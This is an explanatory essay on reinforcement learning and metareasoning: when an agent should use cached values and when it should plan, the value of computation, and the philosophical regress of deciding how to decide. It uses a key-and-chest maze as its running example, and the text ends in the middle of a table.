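# Deciding when to plan: the regress problem and the reliability of learned estimates of the value of computation

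## What are cached values and fresh planning, and what chooses between them?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. An agent here is anything that can observe its situation and act on it, such as a program in a maze, a rat in a box with a lever, or a person leaving work. Its task is to gather as much reward as it can over the long run. The theory draws on artificial intelligence, statistics and control engineering, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to explain how animals and people choose.

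The task is hard because rewards can be delayed. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) break the problem into states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, transitions from one state to the next, and utilities, which measure how good or bad a state is at that moment. An action that brings nothing now may lead to a state where reward is plentiful. So the agent needs to estimate each action's value, which is how much reward it will bring in the end.

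An agent can get a value by looking up a number it stored earlier (a cached value) or by working the number out now from what it knows about consequences (fresh planning). Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with the route home from work. After enough trips, you follow the usual route automatically. But if your partner has asked you to pick up toilet paper, you need to think about where the shop is and plan a new route that passes it.

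### Cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, define caching as assigning an action or situation a single number that sums up all the reward expected to follow eventually. A look-up table may store these numbers, or a neural network may compute them from a description of the situation. Learning them requires no model of how the world works, so researchers call it model-free learning.

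Take an agent in a maze with a locked chest worth 10 and a key that costs 1 to fetch. Write Q(s, a) for the stored value of taking action a in state s. A standard rule for learning it, Q-learning, changes the stored number a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the stored value, and γ discounts later rewards. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected a step ago. Ideally, the error would compare the old prediction with all the reward that actually arrives, but the agent could compute that only at the end. Dolan and Dayan explain that the rule avoids this wait by using the next prediction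 in place of the reward still to come.

All values start at zero, with α at 0.5 and no discounting. In the first episode the agent gets a reward of −1 for fetching the key and reaches a state whose stored value is still 0, so the value of fetching the key drops to −0.5. It then opens the chest and receives 10, which raises the value of opening to 5. In the second episode fetching the key leads to a state worth 5, so the error is −1 + 5 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the value of fetching rises to 1.75. After the third episode it is about 4.1, and it settles towards 9. Going straight to the locked chest has a value of 0, so an agent that always chose the action with the highest value would stop fetching the key after the first episode. Learners of this kind therefore need to try other actions some of the time.

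Once the numbers are good, using them costs next to nothing. The agent compares two of them and acts.

### Fresh planning

A planning agent has a model, in the sense of a representation of which states follow which actions and what reward they bring. Learning that relies on one is model-based learning. The agent builds a tree of possible futures from where it stands and adds up the reward along the branches:

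Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The formula resembles the contents of the bracket above, but the agent now computes the Q on the right instead of retrieving a stored number. It does this by applying the same formula one step further on, repeating until it reaches the end of the tree. For the locked chest, the tree has two branches. Going straight to the chest ends at a shut lid and yields 0. Fetching the key first subtracts 1 but leads to an open lid worth 10, for a total of 9. A planner with the right model can work this out on its first visit, without any practice.

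Animals can benefit from a model too. Dolan and Dayan describe the classic experiments on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze that held no reward. When the experimenters later added a reward, these rats learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze. A learner that adjusts values only after reward should have gained nothing from the earlier exploration.

The tree of possible action sequences is often too large to search fully. With three actions at each step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans. Real planners therefore cut off branches or stop early, and Daw and colleagues treat the resulting inaccuracy as noise that builds up with every step of the search. An agent can also search a few steps ahead and use cached values for the rest, so full planning and pure caching are two ends of a spectrum.

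Researchers can distinguish people's use of cached values from fresh planning by looking at the choices they make after an unusual outcome. In the two-step task, which Kool and colleagues describe, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet on 70% of trips and to the other planet on the rest. The player then chooses an alien there, who may give them treasure. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take that ship again because taking it led to reward, whereas a planner becomes less likely to because the other ship reaches that planet more often. Players show a mixture of both patterns. When they also had to hold two numbers in mind, the planning pattern almost disappeared, which is fairly direct evidence that planning uses a limited mental resource.

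### What each gets wrong when the world changes

Suppose someone permanently empties the chest. An agent that hears of this and plans will immediately work out that fetching the key now yields −1, and won't fetch it. An agent that relies on cached values still values fetching the key at 9. On its first trip after the change, it fetches the key, opens the chest and finds nothing, which lowers the value of *opening* from 10 to 5. The value of fetching doesn't fall until the second trip, because on the first trip the agent updated it before opening the chest, when the value of opening was still 10. With the learning rate used above, the agent makes seven useless trips before fetching the key looks worse than not fetching it.

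Daw and colleagues trace this to cached values being "divorced from the outcomes themselves". *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* similarly says that a model-free learner cannot adjust its behaviour to a change until it has experienced the long-term consequences. A planner only has to update the part of its model affected by the change, such as one blocked road, and every value it computes afterwards reflects the update. Psychologists use this difference in outcome devaluation experiments, where they spoil a reward after training and see whether the animal still works for it.

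Planning can also fail. If the planner has not learned that the chest is empty, it will compute a value of 9 and be as wrong as the cache. A search that stops too soon will miss later outcomes. But planning makes better use of scarce experience, because a single observation about one state immediately affects the computed value of every action that leads there, while caching passes the observation back one step at a time. Caching works best when the agent has had plenty of practice and the environment has not changed, and Daw and colleagues state that in the right circumstances it can serve the agent's aims better than planning.

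### The arbitrator

The arbitrator is the part or rule of an agent that decides which method it uses at a given moment. It need not be a separate module; even a crude rule such as "never plan" counts. Kool and colleagues consider the rule of planning whenever mental resources are free, and object that it gives no guidance when several tasks need the same resources. They propose that the brain tracks the reward each system brings, applies a penalty for the effort of planning, and plans when the extra reward exceeds the penalty. This amounts to estimating the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's choice from a piece of thinking, minus a penalty for doing that thinking. Daw and colleagues propose that the arbitrator use whichever system's estimate is less uncertain.

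The timing of the arbitrator's choice also matters. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, both systems produce a recommendation and the arbitrator picks between them. In the second, the arbitrator picks a system and only that system runs. In the third, both start together and the first to reach an answer controls the action, unless a quality check overrides it. If both systems always run to the end, choosing the cached value saves no computation because the planning is already done. To save computation, the arbitrator has to commit before the planner finishes, so it can't use the planner's result.

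Researchers do not yet know which arrangement brains use. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) notes that most earlier work assumed two independent systems whose influences add up, and that it remains unclear how a single decision emerges when the two conflict.

### Means and ends

A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it regardless of what it leads to, and instrumental value if it leads to something else the agent values. In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what has terminal value, and the learned values only estimate how much reward will follow. In the example, the chest has terminal value because opening it brings the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze, says that the keys have no intrinsic value but have instrumental value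 because opening a chest requires one.

A planner fetches a key because its plan has a branch from the key to the chest. If the chest turns out to be open already, that branch no longer gives a reason to fetch the key. The caching rule adds a reward to the best value at the next state and moves the stored number towards the total. After enough practice the number is 9, but you can't tell from it which state came next or how much of the 9 came from that state. An agent that liked keys for their own sake, and valued them at 9, would store the same number. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* likewise describes the habitual system as retaining which action promises the higher payoff, but not where the action leads.

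This has a counterpart in trained systems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network in mazes with keys and chests and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Such an agent may have come to value keys for themselves, or it may be acting on an instrumental value that no longer fits. Its behaviour alone cannot settle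 which, because either would send it after the spare keys.

Strictly speaking, this agent did not act on cached values. Its training method has a critic, which learns values, and an actor, which learns how likely to make each move, and only the actor chooses moves. Sripada discusses learners that store action weights like the actor's. A good player of rock, paper, scissors ends up with a weight of one third on each throw, but these weights don't estimate what each throw is worth. He argues that value still matters during learning, when reward raises or lowers the weights. The critic's values and the actor's tendencies can also conflict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where a coin had always lain beside the wall at the end of the level, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to that wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all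 114 times it got there. The distinction matters less for the problem of stale estimates, since a stored tendency to fetch keys also stays the same until further learning changes it.

### The key, the chest and the rare episode

The maze becomes a problem about when to plan if the chest is sometimes open. In 99 of 100 episodes it is locked, as before, so fetching the key yields 9 and going straight to the chest yields 0. In the remaining episode it is already open. Planning subtracts 0.2 from the reward each time, always finds the better action, and is the only way for the agent to tell which kind of episode it is in. An agent that does not plan therefore uses the same cached values in both. Real planners are less reliable, but assuming a perfect one makes it easy to see which losses come from the decision not to plan.

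How much the rare episode matters depends on how the detour for the key changes the payoff. In the small-loss version, somebody takes part of the open chest's contents while the agent is away, and the trip yields 5. In the visible large-loss version, the agent runs into something harmful on the way and ends up with −20. In the hidden large-loss version, the open chest holds far more than usual at first, but only the ordinary 10 is left when the agent returns with the key.

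| Episode | Going straight | Fetching the key | Loss from fetching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest locked (99 in 100) | 0 | 9 | none |
| Chest open, small loss | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Chest open, visible large loss | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| Chest open, hidden large loss | 39 | 9 | 30 |

The payoffs leave out the 0.2 for planning. The two large losses are the same size, but the visible one gives the agent a payoff of −20 to learn from. After the hidden one, the agent receives 9, exactly what the key brings in any other episode, and never observes the 39 it could have had.

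## Why does deciding whether to think lead to a regress?

Planning in the maze costs 0.2 each time, and the classical theory of rational choice does not account for this cost. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped build the theory of personal probability, saw the problem. Suppose you have to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory tells you to act on everything that follows logically from what you know, which includes the digit, so you ought to compute it. But if the prize is 10 and a blind guess wins one time in ten, computing the digit raises your expected winnings by only 9, and you would do better to guess if the computation costs more than that. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking, discussing Savage's remark, calls the problem entirely general.

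### The value of computation

One way to allow for the cost is to treat a piece of thinking as something the agent can buy. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, developed a theory of this kind. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition, the value of a computation c in a belief state b is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs c and then goes on thinking in the best possible way, minus the cost of all that thinking:

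VOC(c, b) = E[ max μ(a, b′) ] − max μ(a, b) − E[ total cost of thinking ]

Here b is what the agent believes now, and b′ is what it will believe when it stops thinking. The function μ(a, b) is the payoff it expects from action a given beliefs b, and E averages over the possible results of thinking. Thinking is worthwhile only when it might change what the agent does, because if the same action is best whatever the results, the first two terms are equal and only the cost term remains.

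*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats deciding whether to think as a decision process, with states, actions and rewards like those of the maze. A state is a record of the results the agent has computed so far, which determines its beliefs. The actions are the computations it could do next, and stopping. Each computation gives a reward of −c, where c is the penalty for computing, and stopping gives the expected reward of whichever real action then looks best. The paper calls this a metalevel decision problem, to distinguish it from the object-level problem of what to do in the world. Simulating a disaster carries the same penalty as any other simulation, so a planner that imagines walking into the harmful thing in the maze receives −0.2 rather than −20.

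The metalevel problem in the maze is very small. The agent believes with probability 0.99 that the chest is locked, and it can either plan once or stop. If it stops, it fetches the key, because fetching it has the higher expected payoff.

| Version | Stop and fetch the key | Plan, then act | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 8.96 | 8.81 | −0.15 |
| Visible large loss | 8.71 | 8.81 | 0.10 |
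| Hidden large loss | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0.10 |

These values are averages over both kinds of episode. If the chest is locked, planning is worth −0.2, because the agent would choose the key even without planning. If the chest is open, planning is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 in the small-loss version and 30 − 0.2 = 29.8 in the other two. The agent can't tell beforehand whether the chest is locked, so it has to use the average, which makes planning worthwhile in the other two versions but not in the small-loss version.

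Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain on average if it learned everything for free) divided by the cost of one computation. In the small-loss version, perfect information is worth 0.05 and the limit is a quarter of a plan, so an agent that can only plan fully or not at all should not plan. In the large-loss versions, perfect information is worth 0.30, which leaves room for one plan. The limit holds only on average, so when results keep cancelling each other out, even the best policy can keep computing until the total cost exceeds what the decision is worth.

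### The regress

I. J. Good, who proposed in 1968 to control the search of chess programs in this way, later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act. Such an agent pays for every computation except the ones that solve the metalevel problem. The table has the same gap, since the multiplications behind it cost the agent nothing. Once the agent has to pay for them too, there is a regress:

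1. An agent should plan only if the value of computation is positive.
2. Finding out whether it is positive takes computation.
3. That computation has a cost.
4. An agent should carry out any costly computation only if that computation's own value is positive.

So before the agent works out whether planning is worthwhile, it should work out whether that calculation is itself worthwhile, and so on without end. The regress depends mainly on the fourth premise, which extends a sensible rule about planning to every computation, including the ones that apply the rule. Whether the second premise holds depends on the agent. An agent that follows a rule like "never plan" needs no calculation to decide, so it never enters the regress, though its rule may be a bad one.

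The maze also shows how little an agent may gain by calculating whether to plan. Suppose that, contrary to the earlier assumption, some calculation could reveal whether the chest is open without any planning. In the small-loss version, the agent would otherwise never plan, so the calculation would gain it 4.8 in one episode out of 100, or 0.048 on average. In the large-loss versions, it would otherwise plan every time, so the calculation would save it 0.2 in the other 99, or 0.198 on average. If doing the calculation reduces the agent's reward by more than this average, the agent is worse off even if the calculation is always right. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, expects this to be common. He argues that when the underlying planner is good, perfect metareasoning (reasoning about what to think about) will probably do worse than none, because the agent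 without it reaches the same answer with less computation. He adds that a limited amount of metareasoning can still do better than either.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include the extra level in their equations. They split the total time for a problem into the time spent executing a solution, the time spent planning how to solve it, and a constant for working out the best split. In one of their examples, which leaves out planning time, a program refines an answer with diminishing returns while each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the answer's value. It should stop after 9.16 seconds, or after 2.23 if the loss per second doubles. Finding the stopping time takes only 0.01 seconds, because the program just puts numbers into a formula. The constant doesn't include the work somebody did to derive the formula and establish that it fits the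 problem.

### Choosing, justifying and learning

People often use "the regress" to mean any of three different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

One form of the regress arises if an agent must choose a procedure before it can use one, and must use a procedure to make that choice. The agent can then never begin. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, studies this form and follows the chain of choices past every finite level. In practice, animals and programs avoid this regress because they start with a procedure that they did not choose, given to them by evolution or a programmer.

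An agent with a built-in rule does stop, but we can still ask what makes it rational to stop there and not one level higher or lower. Whoever evaluates the agent faces this problem of justification even if the agent never computes anything about its own thinking. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the regress as one in which models of rational choice, once they include the limits of the mind, generate decision problems of higher and higher order. Savage's question is also about justification, because he was asking whether a theory could be consistent, and people can place bets whatever the answer.

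Learning poses another problem, which arises even without an infinite series. An agent can estimate the expected value of planning beforehand, for instance from how much planning has helped in similar situations, but it can't know how much it will gain by planning this time. In the maze, the agent finds out that a plan was worth 29.8 only by making the plan and comparing the recommended action with the one it would have taken using its cached values. If it doesn't plan, it saves the computation but gets no such comparison.

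Treating these problems as one makes some proposals look better than they are. A hard-wired rule for when to plan completely solves the problem of choosing, but it provides neither a justification for following the rule nor information about episodes in which the agent did not plan. Similarly, an agent in the maze could not use a proof that some stopping point is rational to find out whether today's chest is open.

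### How hard an exact answer is

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that the calculation one level up can be very hard, even ignoring the levels above it. They study three problems that most metareasoning systems would have to solve as special cases. The regress therefore matters more than it would if that calculation were always trivial.

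The first problem is to divide thinking time among several tasks. Suppose a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city. An extra hour can therefore change the whole schedule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof shows that it contains the knapsack problem, where you pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. They note that the result leaves open methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small, and that the problem becomes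 easy if every extra hour saves less than the one before.

In another of their problems, an agent must decide which of its options to examine before picking one. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites but has time for only some of the tests. The choice is difficult because a good second test depends on the result of the first, which the robot doesn't know in advance. With five units of time, it should test for silver, and then test for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete ones) even when one test settles each option and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1. The last problem is to pick a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in. It is NP-hard under a natural restriction and PSPACE-hard without it, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

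*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) gives a result that sounds more hopeful, for an agent with a single planning program. At every moment, the agent either runs the program a little longer or takes the action the program currently recommends. Solving this metalevel problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. The proof solves it by running the planner until it halts, recording every internal configuration it passes through, pairing each configuration with each state of the world, and solving the resulting decision problem by standard methods.

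This does not contradict the hardness results. Conitzer and Sandholm's agents have to choose what to think about, and the number of possible schedules grows very quickly. Lin and colleagues' agent only chooses whether to continue along one fixed line of thought. Lin and colleagues also state their bound in units of the planner's running time, so metareasoning is still slow if the planner is slow.

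Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is useless to an agent that wants to save effort. It may require the agent to solve the planning problem completely to find out whether to start on it. In the maze, the agent would have to make the plan and see that the lid is open before it could conclude that the plan was worth making. The recipe also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. And since exact metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than the planning it is supposed to control, the agent has to decide how to divide its time between the two. Lin and colleagues conclude that this further decision problem leads to an infinite regress of problems, each taking more computation than the last.

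### Looking one step ahead

Much of the difficulty comes from the words "in the best possible way" in the definition, which make the value of a computation depend on the computations that will follow it. In Sezener's example, a chess player short of time may ignore a complicated move because she doubts she could think it through. She would have to foresee all her later computations to value the next one exactly.

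The usual shortcut is the one-step, or myopic, approximation, in which the agent assumes it can do at most one more computation before acting. It does that computation if the expected improvement outweighs the resources used. Hay and colleagues note that this tends to make the agent stop computing too early, because changing its choice of action often takes more than one computation.

Suppose the agent plans in two steps that cost 0.1 each. The first lays out the possible routes, and the second follows them as far as the lid. Laying out the routes never changes the choice by itself, so its one-step value is −0.1 and the agent stops. If it had taken that step, the second would have been worth 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the large-loss versions. Together, the two steps are worth the same 0.10 as before. Repeating the estimate later doesn't help, because the first step's value is −0.1 every time. Conitzer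 and Sandholm mention that real algorithms often begin with a set-up phase like this, in which nothing improves.

Hay and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the best policy calls for another computation whenever the one-step rule does. A positive estimate is therefore a sound reason to think, but the rule can stop too early when the benefit would take more than one computation to appear. They also tested a rule that considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action. In a simulated choice among 25 actions, it clearly beat the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change the decision.

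Even so, rough estimates can be useful. Lin and colleagues tested a one-step rule on an agent crossing a large grid in strong winds, where its initial policy incurred about ten times the penalty of the best one. The rule predicts how much the next round of planning will help from how much the last round changed the planner's estimates. It did better than planning for a fixed time at the start or planning at random moments, even when those methods had their best settings. The rule gained little when the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. The wind sometimes blew the agent into a square it had never visited. Because the agent had no record of how planning had gone there, it stopped to think, and the wind blew it into another unfamiliar square.

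Lin and colleagues tried to remedy short-sightedness by looking further ahead, but performance was poor because each prediction about a later round of thinking depended on an uncertain prediction about the round before.

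## Is there a rational place to stop the regress?

A built-in rule makes an agent stop thinking, but it doesn't show that stopping there is rational. One way to look for a justification is to follow the regress all the way up and see whether it ends.

### Following the regress to its end

Lipman starts from the idea that an agent with limited rationality doesn't see everything that follows from what it knows. He imagines someone choosing between $100 and a sum that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has the number in front of them, so in one sense they know what the second option pays. But until they work out whether the number is prime, the payment is as uncertain to them as a bet.

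Because they are uncertain, the person has another option besides the original two, which is to try to compute the answer. Computing it raises new uncertainties, such as whether their calculator can handle the job, and new ways of dealing with them, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman calls the original set of actions D0. D1 adds procedures for choosing among those actions, D2 adds ways of choosing among the procedures, and so on. In the maze, D0 contains fetching the key and going straight to the chest, D1 adds planning, and D2 adds ways of finding out whether planning is worthwhile.

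The regress would end at a fixed point, which here means a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options, so there are none left to add.

Pooling the options from all the finite levels can still leave some out. Lipman describes a procedure that does one computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about the uncertainty that first appears at level 1, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, because it eventually goes beyond each one, so the pool doesn't contain it either, even though every step is available there. The modeller therefore has to add another level above all the finite ones.

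Mathematicians number such levels with transfinite ordinals, which continue the count after all the finite numbers. Adding one more level doesn't solve the problem, because a new procedure can again fall outside all the existing levels. The sequence has to be long enough that the levels any procedure draws on all lie below some level in the sequence. Suppose each computation has at most countably many possible results (no more than there are whole numbers) and draws on at most countably many levels. A whole procedure then draws on at most countably many levels too. Some ordinals are so large that any countable set of levels below them has an upper bound that is also below them. By that stage, every procedure has already appeared at some lower level, so the set of options stops growing. Lipman proves that such a stage always exists, however many results a computation can have.

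The proof needs a limit on how much a single computation can settle. Without one, there would always be more possible computations than any description of the agent's uncertainty could cover. Pooling the finite levels is enough under stricter limits, where each computation has finitely many results and settles finitely many uncertainties, and no procedure exceeds a fixed number of steps. An agent with a deadline may well meet these stricter limits.

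The agent does none of this itself. Lipman says the modeller uses the sequence to describe all the agent's options and how good each one seems before any computation. He argues that once this description is complete, we have to assume the agent takes the option that seems best to it, because we could not otherwise explain its choice. An agent can therefore have limited rationality and still choose the way of thinking that seems best to it.

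The main weakness of this answer is that it allows the agent's perceptions to be, in Lipman's words, "totally inaccurate". His proof takes them as given, and he leaves open how they arise from the facts. In the visible large-loss maze, an agent satisfies the theory if never planning seems best to it, even though it loses 0.10 per episode on average. The agent can't use the fixed point to check itself either, because no procedure in the final set can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

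Thorstad objects that the effort needed to solve problems grows quickly at higher levels while the extra benefit soon becomes small, so the transfinite levels have little to do with the problems real agents face. Lipman can reply that his agent never works through the levels, but that doesn't explain why a description with so many levels is the right one for an agent that uses two or three.

### When the levels never settle

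Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, reaches a much less comfortable conclusion, using a model adapted from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser. He agrees that an infinite series is not a defect in itself. Game theorists, for example, use the idea of common knowledge, in which each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever. He considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level onwards, and vicious otherwise.

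Mongin's example is a firm that chooses its output according to the wage rate. It pays programmers to calculate the best output, but the first calculation leaves out what the programmers cost. Each further calculation includes the cost of the previous one but leaves out its own. He also assumes that a rule costs more to run if it can produce more distinct decisions.

Suppose the best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high, so the full rule can produce two different decisions. If wages are low today, the rule "make 100 whatever the wage" leads to the same output and costs less. If wages are high, the same is true of "make 60 whatever the wage". The best policy at the second level is therefore to pick one of these two simple rules according to the wage. But this policy also has two possible results, so at the third level the firm can save by replacing it in the same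 way. Mongin proves that, under his assumption, the regress never settles unless the best rule was constant from the start.

He concludes that optimising can be irrational. He calls a principle reflectively coherent if it gives the same answer when the agent also uses the principle to decide how to apply it. Optimising fails this test in the firm's case.

The savings in the illustration are suspicious, though, because someone has to look at the wage and know which output suits it before choosing "make 100" as today's rule. The original rule did the same work, but the second level treats it as free. The factory also makes 100 units on every low-wage day whichever level is in control, so only the rule behind the output changes. With other costs the output could change too, but here the argument shows that optimising fails to settle on a method, not that it fails to settle on an act. Mongin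 says that the result depends on his assumptions, including that the same wage affects the costs at every level, and he calls it an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

Lipman and Mongin differ mainly over whether an agent that already has a view of how good its options are must spend resources to choose between them. Lipman's agent has a gut-level view of every option before it computes anything, and can act on that view without spending any. Mongin's firm incurs a cost for each selection, and that cost appears one level later. An agent that looks up a stored number is closer to Lipman's, since the lookup uses almost no resources. But it also has Lipman's problem, because the number could be wrong.

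Defenders of optimising sometimes reply that every principle of decision leads to an infinite regress, so the objection applies equally to all of them. Mongin answers with a routine that optimises up to some level and then keeps the same recommendation at every higher level, so it settles by construction. He adds that this routine may be grossly inefficient. Passing his test for settling therefore doesn't show that an agent has stopped in a good place, since a rule of never planning would also pass.

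### Rules the agent does not have to approve

Holly Smith asks in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) whether there is a regress problem at all. Hanti Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and he takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop.

One possible explanation is that a rule can be right for an agent who has never approved it. Tarsney argues for this in *Metanormative Regress*, using a related regress that comes from uncertainty about principles instead of the time and effort that thinking takes. Someone unsure whether Kantianism or utilitarianism is true might follow the theory they find more probable, but they could also be unsure about that principle, and about any principle for choosing between such principles. If a principle applied only to people who accepted it,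 someone with doubts at every level could never make a rational choice. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that at least one principle applies to agents whatever they believe about it. He calls this view externalism and counts Hanti Lin's answer as a version of it. Lin's answer is based on adaptive rationality, which judges a way of deciding by how well it suits the agent's environment.

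In the small-loss maze, this standard would make "never plan" a rational rule, because an agent does better there by following it than by planning every time. The agent doesn't need to know that or to have compared the alternatives, so no further level is needed. But the same rule is bad in the large-loss versions, and an agent may not be able to tell which version it is in. If the standard applies regardless of what the agent believes, the agent can be irrational without being able to find out.

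Trammell (2021) shows that an agent can reach a definite verdict even if it is uncertain at every level. If we can measure how choiceworthy acts are, and not just rank them, then under some further conditions the hierarchy of doubts converges to a precise value for each act in a finite set. Weaker conditions suffice if the hierarchy continues through the transfinite ordinals, which resembles Lipman's result. As in Lipman's case, though, the agent's view of its options can converge without being accurate.

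A more familiar suggestion is to stop when things are good enough. Thorstad illustrates this method, called satisficing, with someone booking a hotel room for a conference. They want a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. They look at rooms one at a time and take the first that meets all four conditions, even if a better room is next on the list. In 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent end the regress by deciding, at some level, to deliberate no further and to act by satisficing.

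Thorstad replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone who doubts that stopping at a given level is rational wants a reason to stop there, and an agent that acts without deliberating has no guarantee that the result will be good enough. Satisficing also requires the agent to decide what to aim for, in what order to look at the options, and when to lower or raise its aims, and people often deliberate about all of these.

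Suppose the agent in the maze fetches the key without planning if the average payoff from doing so reaches some target, and plans otherwise. In the hidden large-loss version, this payoff is 9.00 and planning is worthwhile, so the target has to be above 9.00. In the small-loss version, the payoff is 8.96 and planning isn't worthwhile, so the target has to be 8.96 or less. No target works in both versions, and to choose the right one the agent would need to know how much planning is worth.

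Satisficing can also be a standard for judging acts, under which an act is rational if its result is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defends a view of this kind with the example of someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price when they could get more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity.

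### Judging the act and the thinking separately

Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Many who study limited rationality go further and say that an act is rational if the way of thinking that produced it was rational. Stopping would then be easy to justify, because any act that followed from a good stopping rule would be rational.

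Thorstad argues that it makes things too easy, and uses a puzzle to show why. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They simplify the problem by treating "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar", which leaves 10 cents for the ball.

Thorstad cites evidence that these people do watch for mistakes, contrary to what psychologists first thought. They take longer and feel less sure of their answers than they do on similar puzzles with no tempting wrong answer. Whatever controls their thinking then has to let the quick answer through or override it with an explicit calculation. The only way to catch every mistake is to calculate every time, which would waste too much effort on problems where the quick answer was fine. A person whose control of thinking is rational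 will therefore sometimes accept a wrong answer.

If the person goes on to bet that the ball costs 10 cents, Thorstad wants to say that the bet and the thinking behind it were irrational, but that the control which allowed that thinking was rational. He therefore assesses each level separately, asking whether the agent did the best thing available at that level. The time and effort that thinking takes matter when we judge how the agent deliberated, but not when we judge the bet. He calls this approach level separation.

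The evidence for rational control is less clear than the distinction. People who notice a risk of error and still give the wrong answer may have a sensible threshold for overriding quick answers, or one that is too high. Thorstad points out that when researchers change the numbers in the puzzle, people tend not to make the mistake, which suggests that few bad answers get through overall. To show that the threshold is the best one, we would also need to know how harmful the mistakes are and how much effort it would take to avoid them.

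Level separation turns the regress into a list of separate decision problems, such as how to act, how to deliberate and how to control deliberation. An agent faces the problem at a given level only if it has options there that it can take as a rational agent. On many views, people have such options only at the first few levels. If an agent does have options at a higher level, such as the twelfth, the best one may be to do nothing, because deliberating there would take too much effort and be too unreliable. The agent also doesn't have to calculate which option is best at each level. Thorstad separates the standard for judging a way of thinking from the process that meets it, and suggests that people may control their thinking largely through feelings about how it is going.

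The small-loss maze is a simple case in which rational control allows a bad decision. Never planning is the better policy there, but an agent that follows it fetches the key even when the chest is open, and gets 5 instead of 10.

Whether that act was irrational or just unlucky depends on what we count as the agent's knowledge. Fetching the key was the better choice given only the odds, but going straight was better if we also count what a plan would have shown. The bet on the ball is likewise irrational only if we count what the person could have worked out, because the right price follows from what they already know. Level separation therefore judges acts by the standard that troubled Savage, but the standard is less troubling here because an agent can fail to meet it while controlling its thinking as well as possible.

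### Choosing a program instead

Stuart Russell, who had earlier helped develop the theory of the value of computation, later proposed a different standard with Devika Subramanian. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they ask which program would do best if it ran on a given machine in a given environment. An agent that runs this program is bounded optimal:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here l is any program that the machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is how well the agent does in environment E when M runs l. The formula has no separate term for computation time, because a program that computes for too long will do worse on that machine. The formula also doesn't require the agent to choose how to decide. The best program might include some reasoning about when to plan, or it might follow a fixed rule.

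The best program depends on both the machine and the environment, as the small-loss maze shows if we compare two simple programs.

| Conditions | Never plan | Always plan |
|---|---|---|
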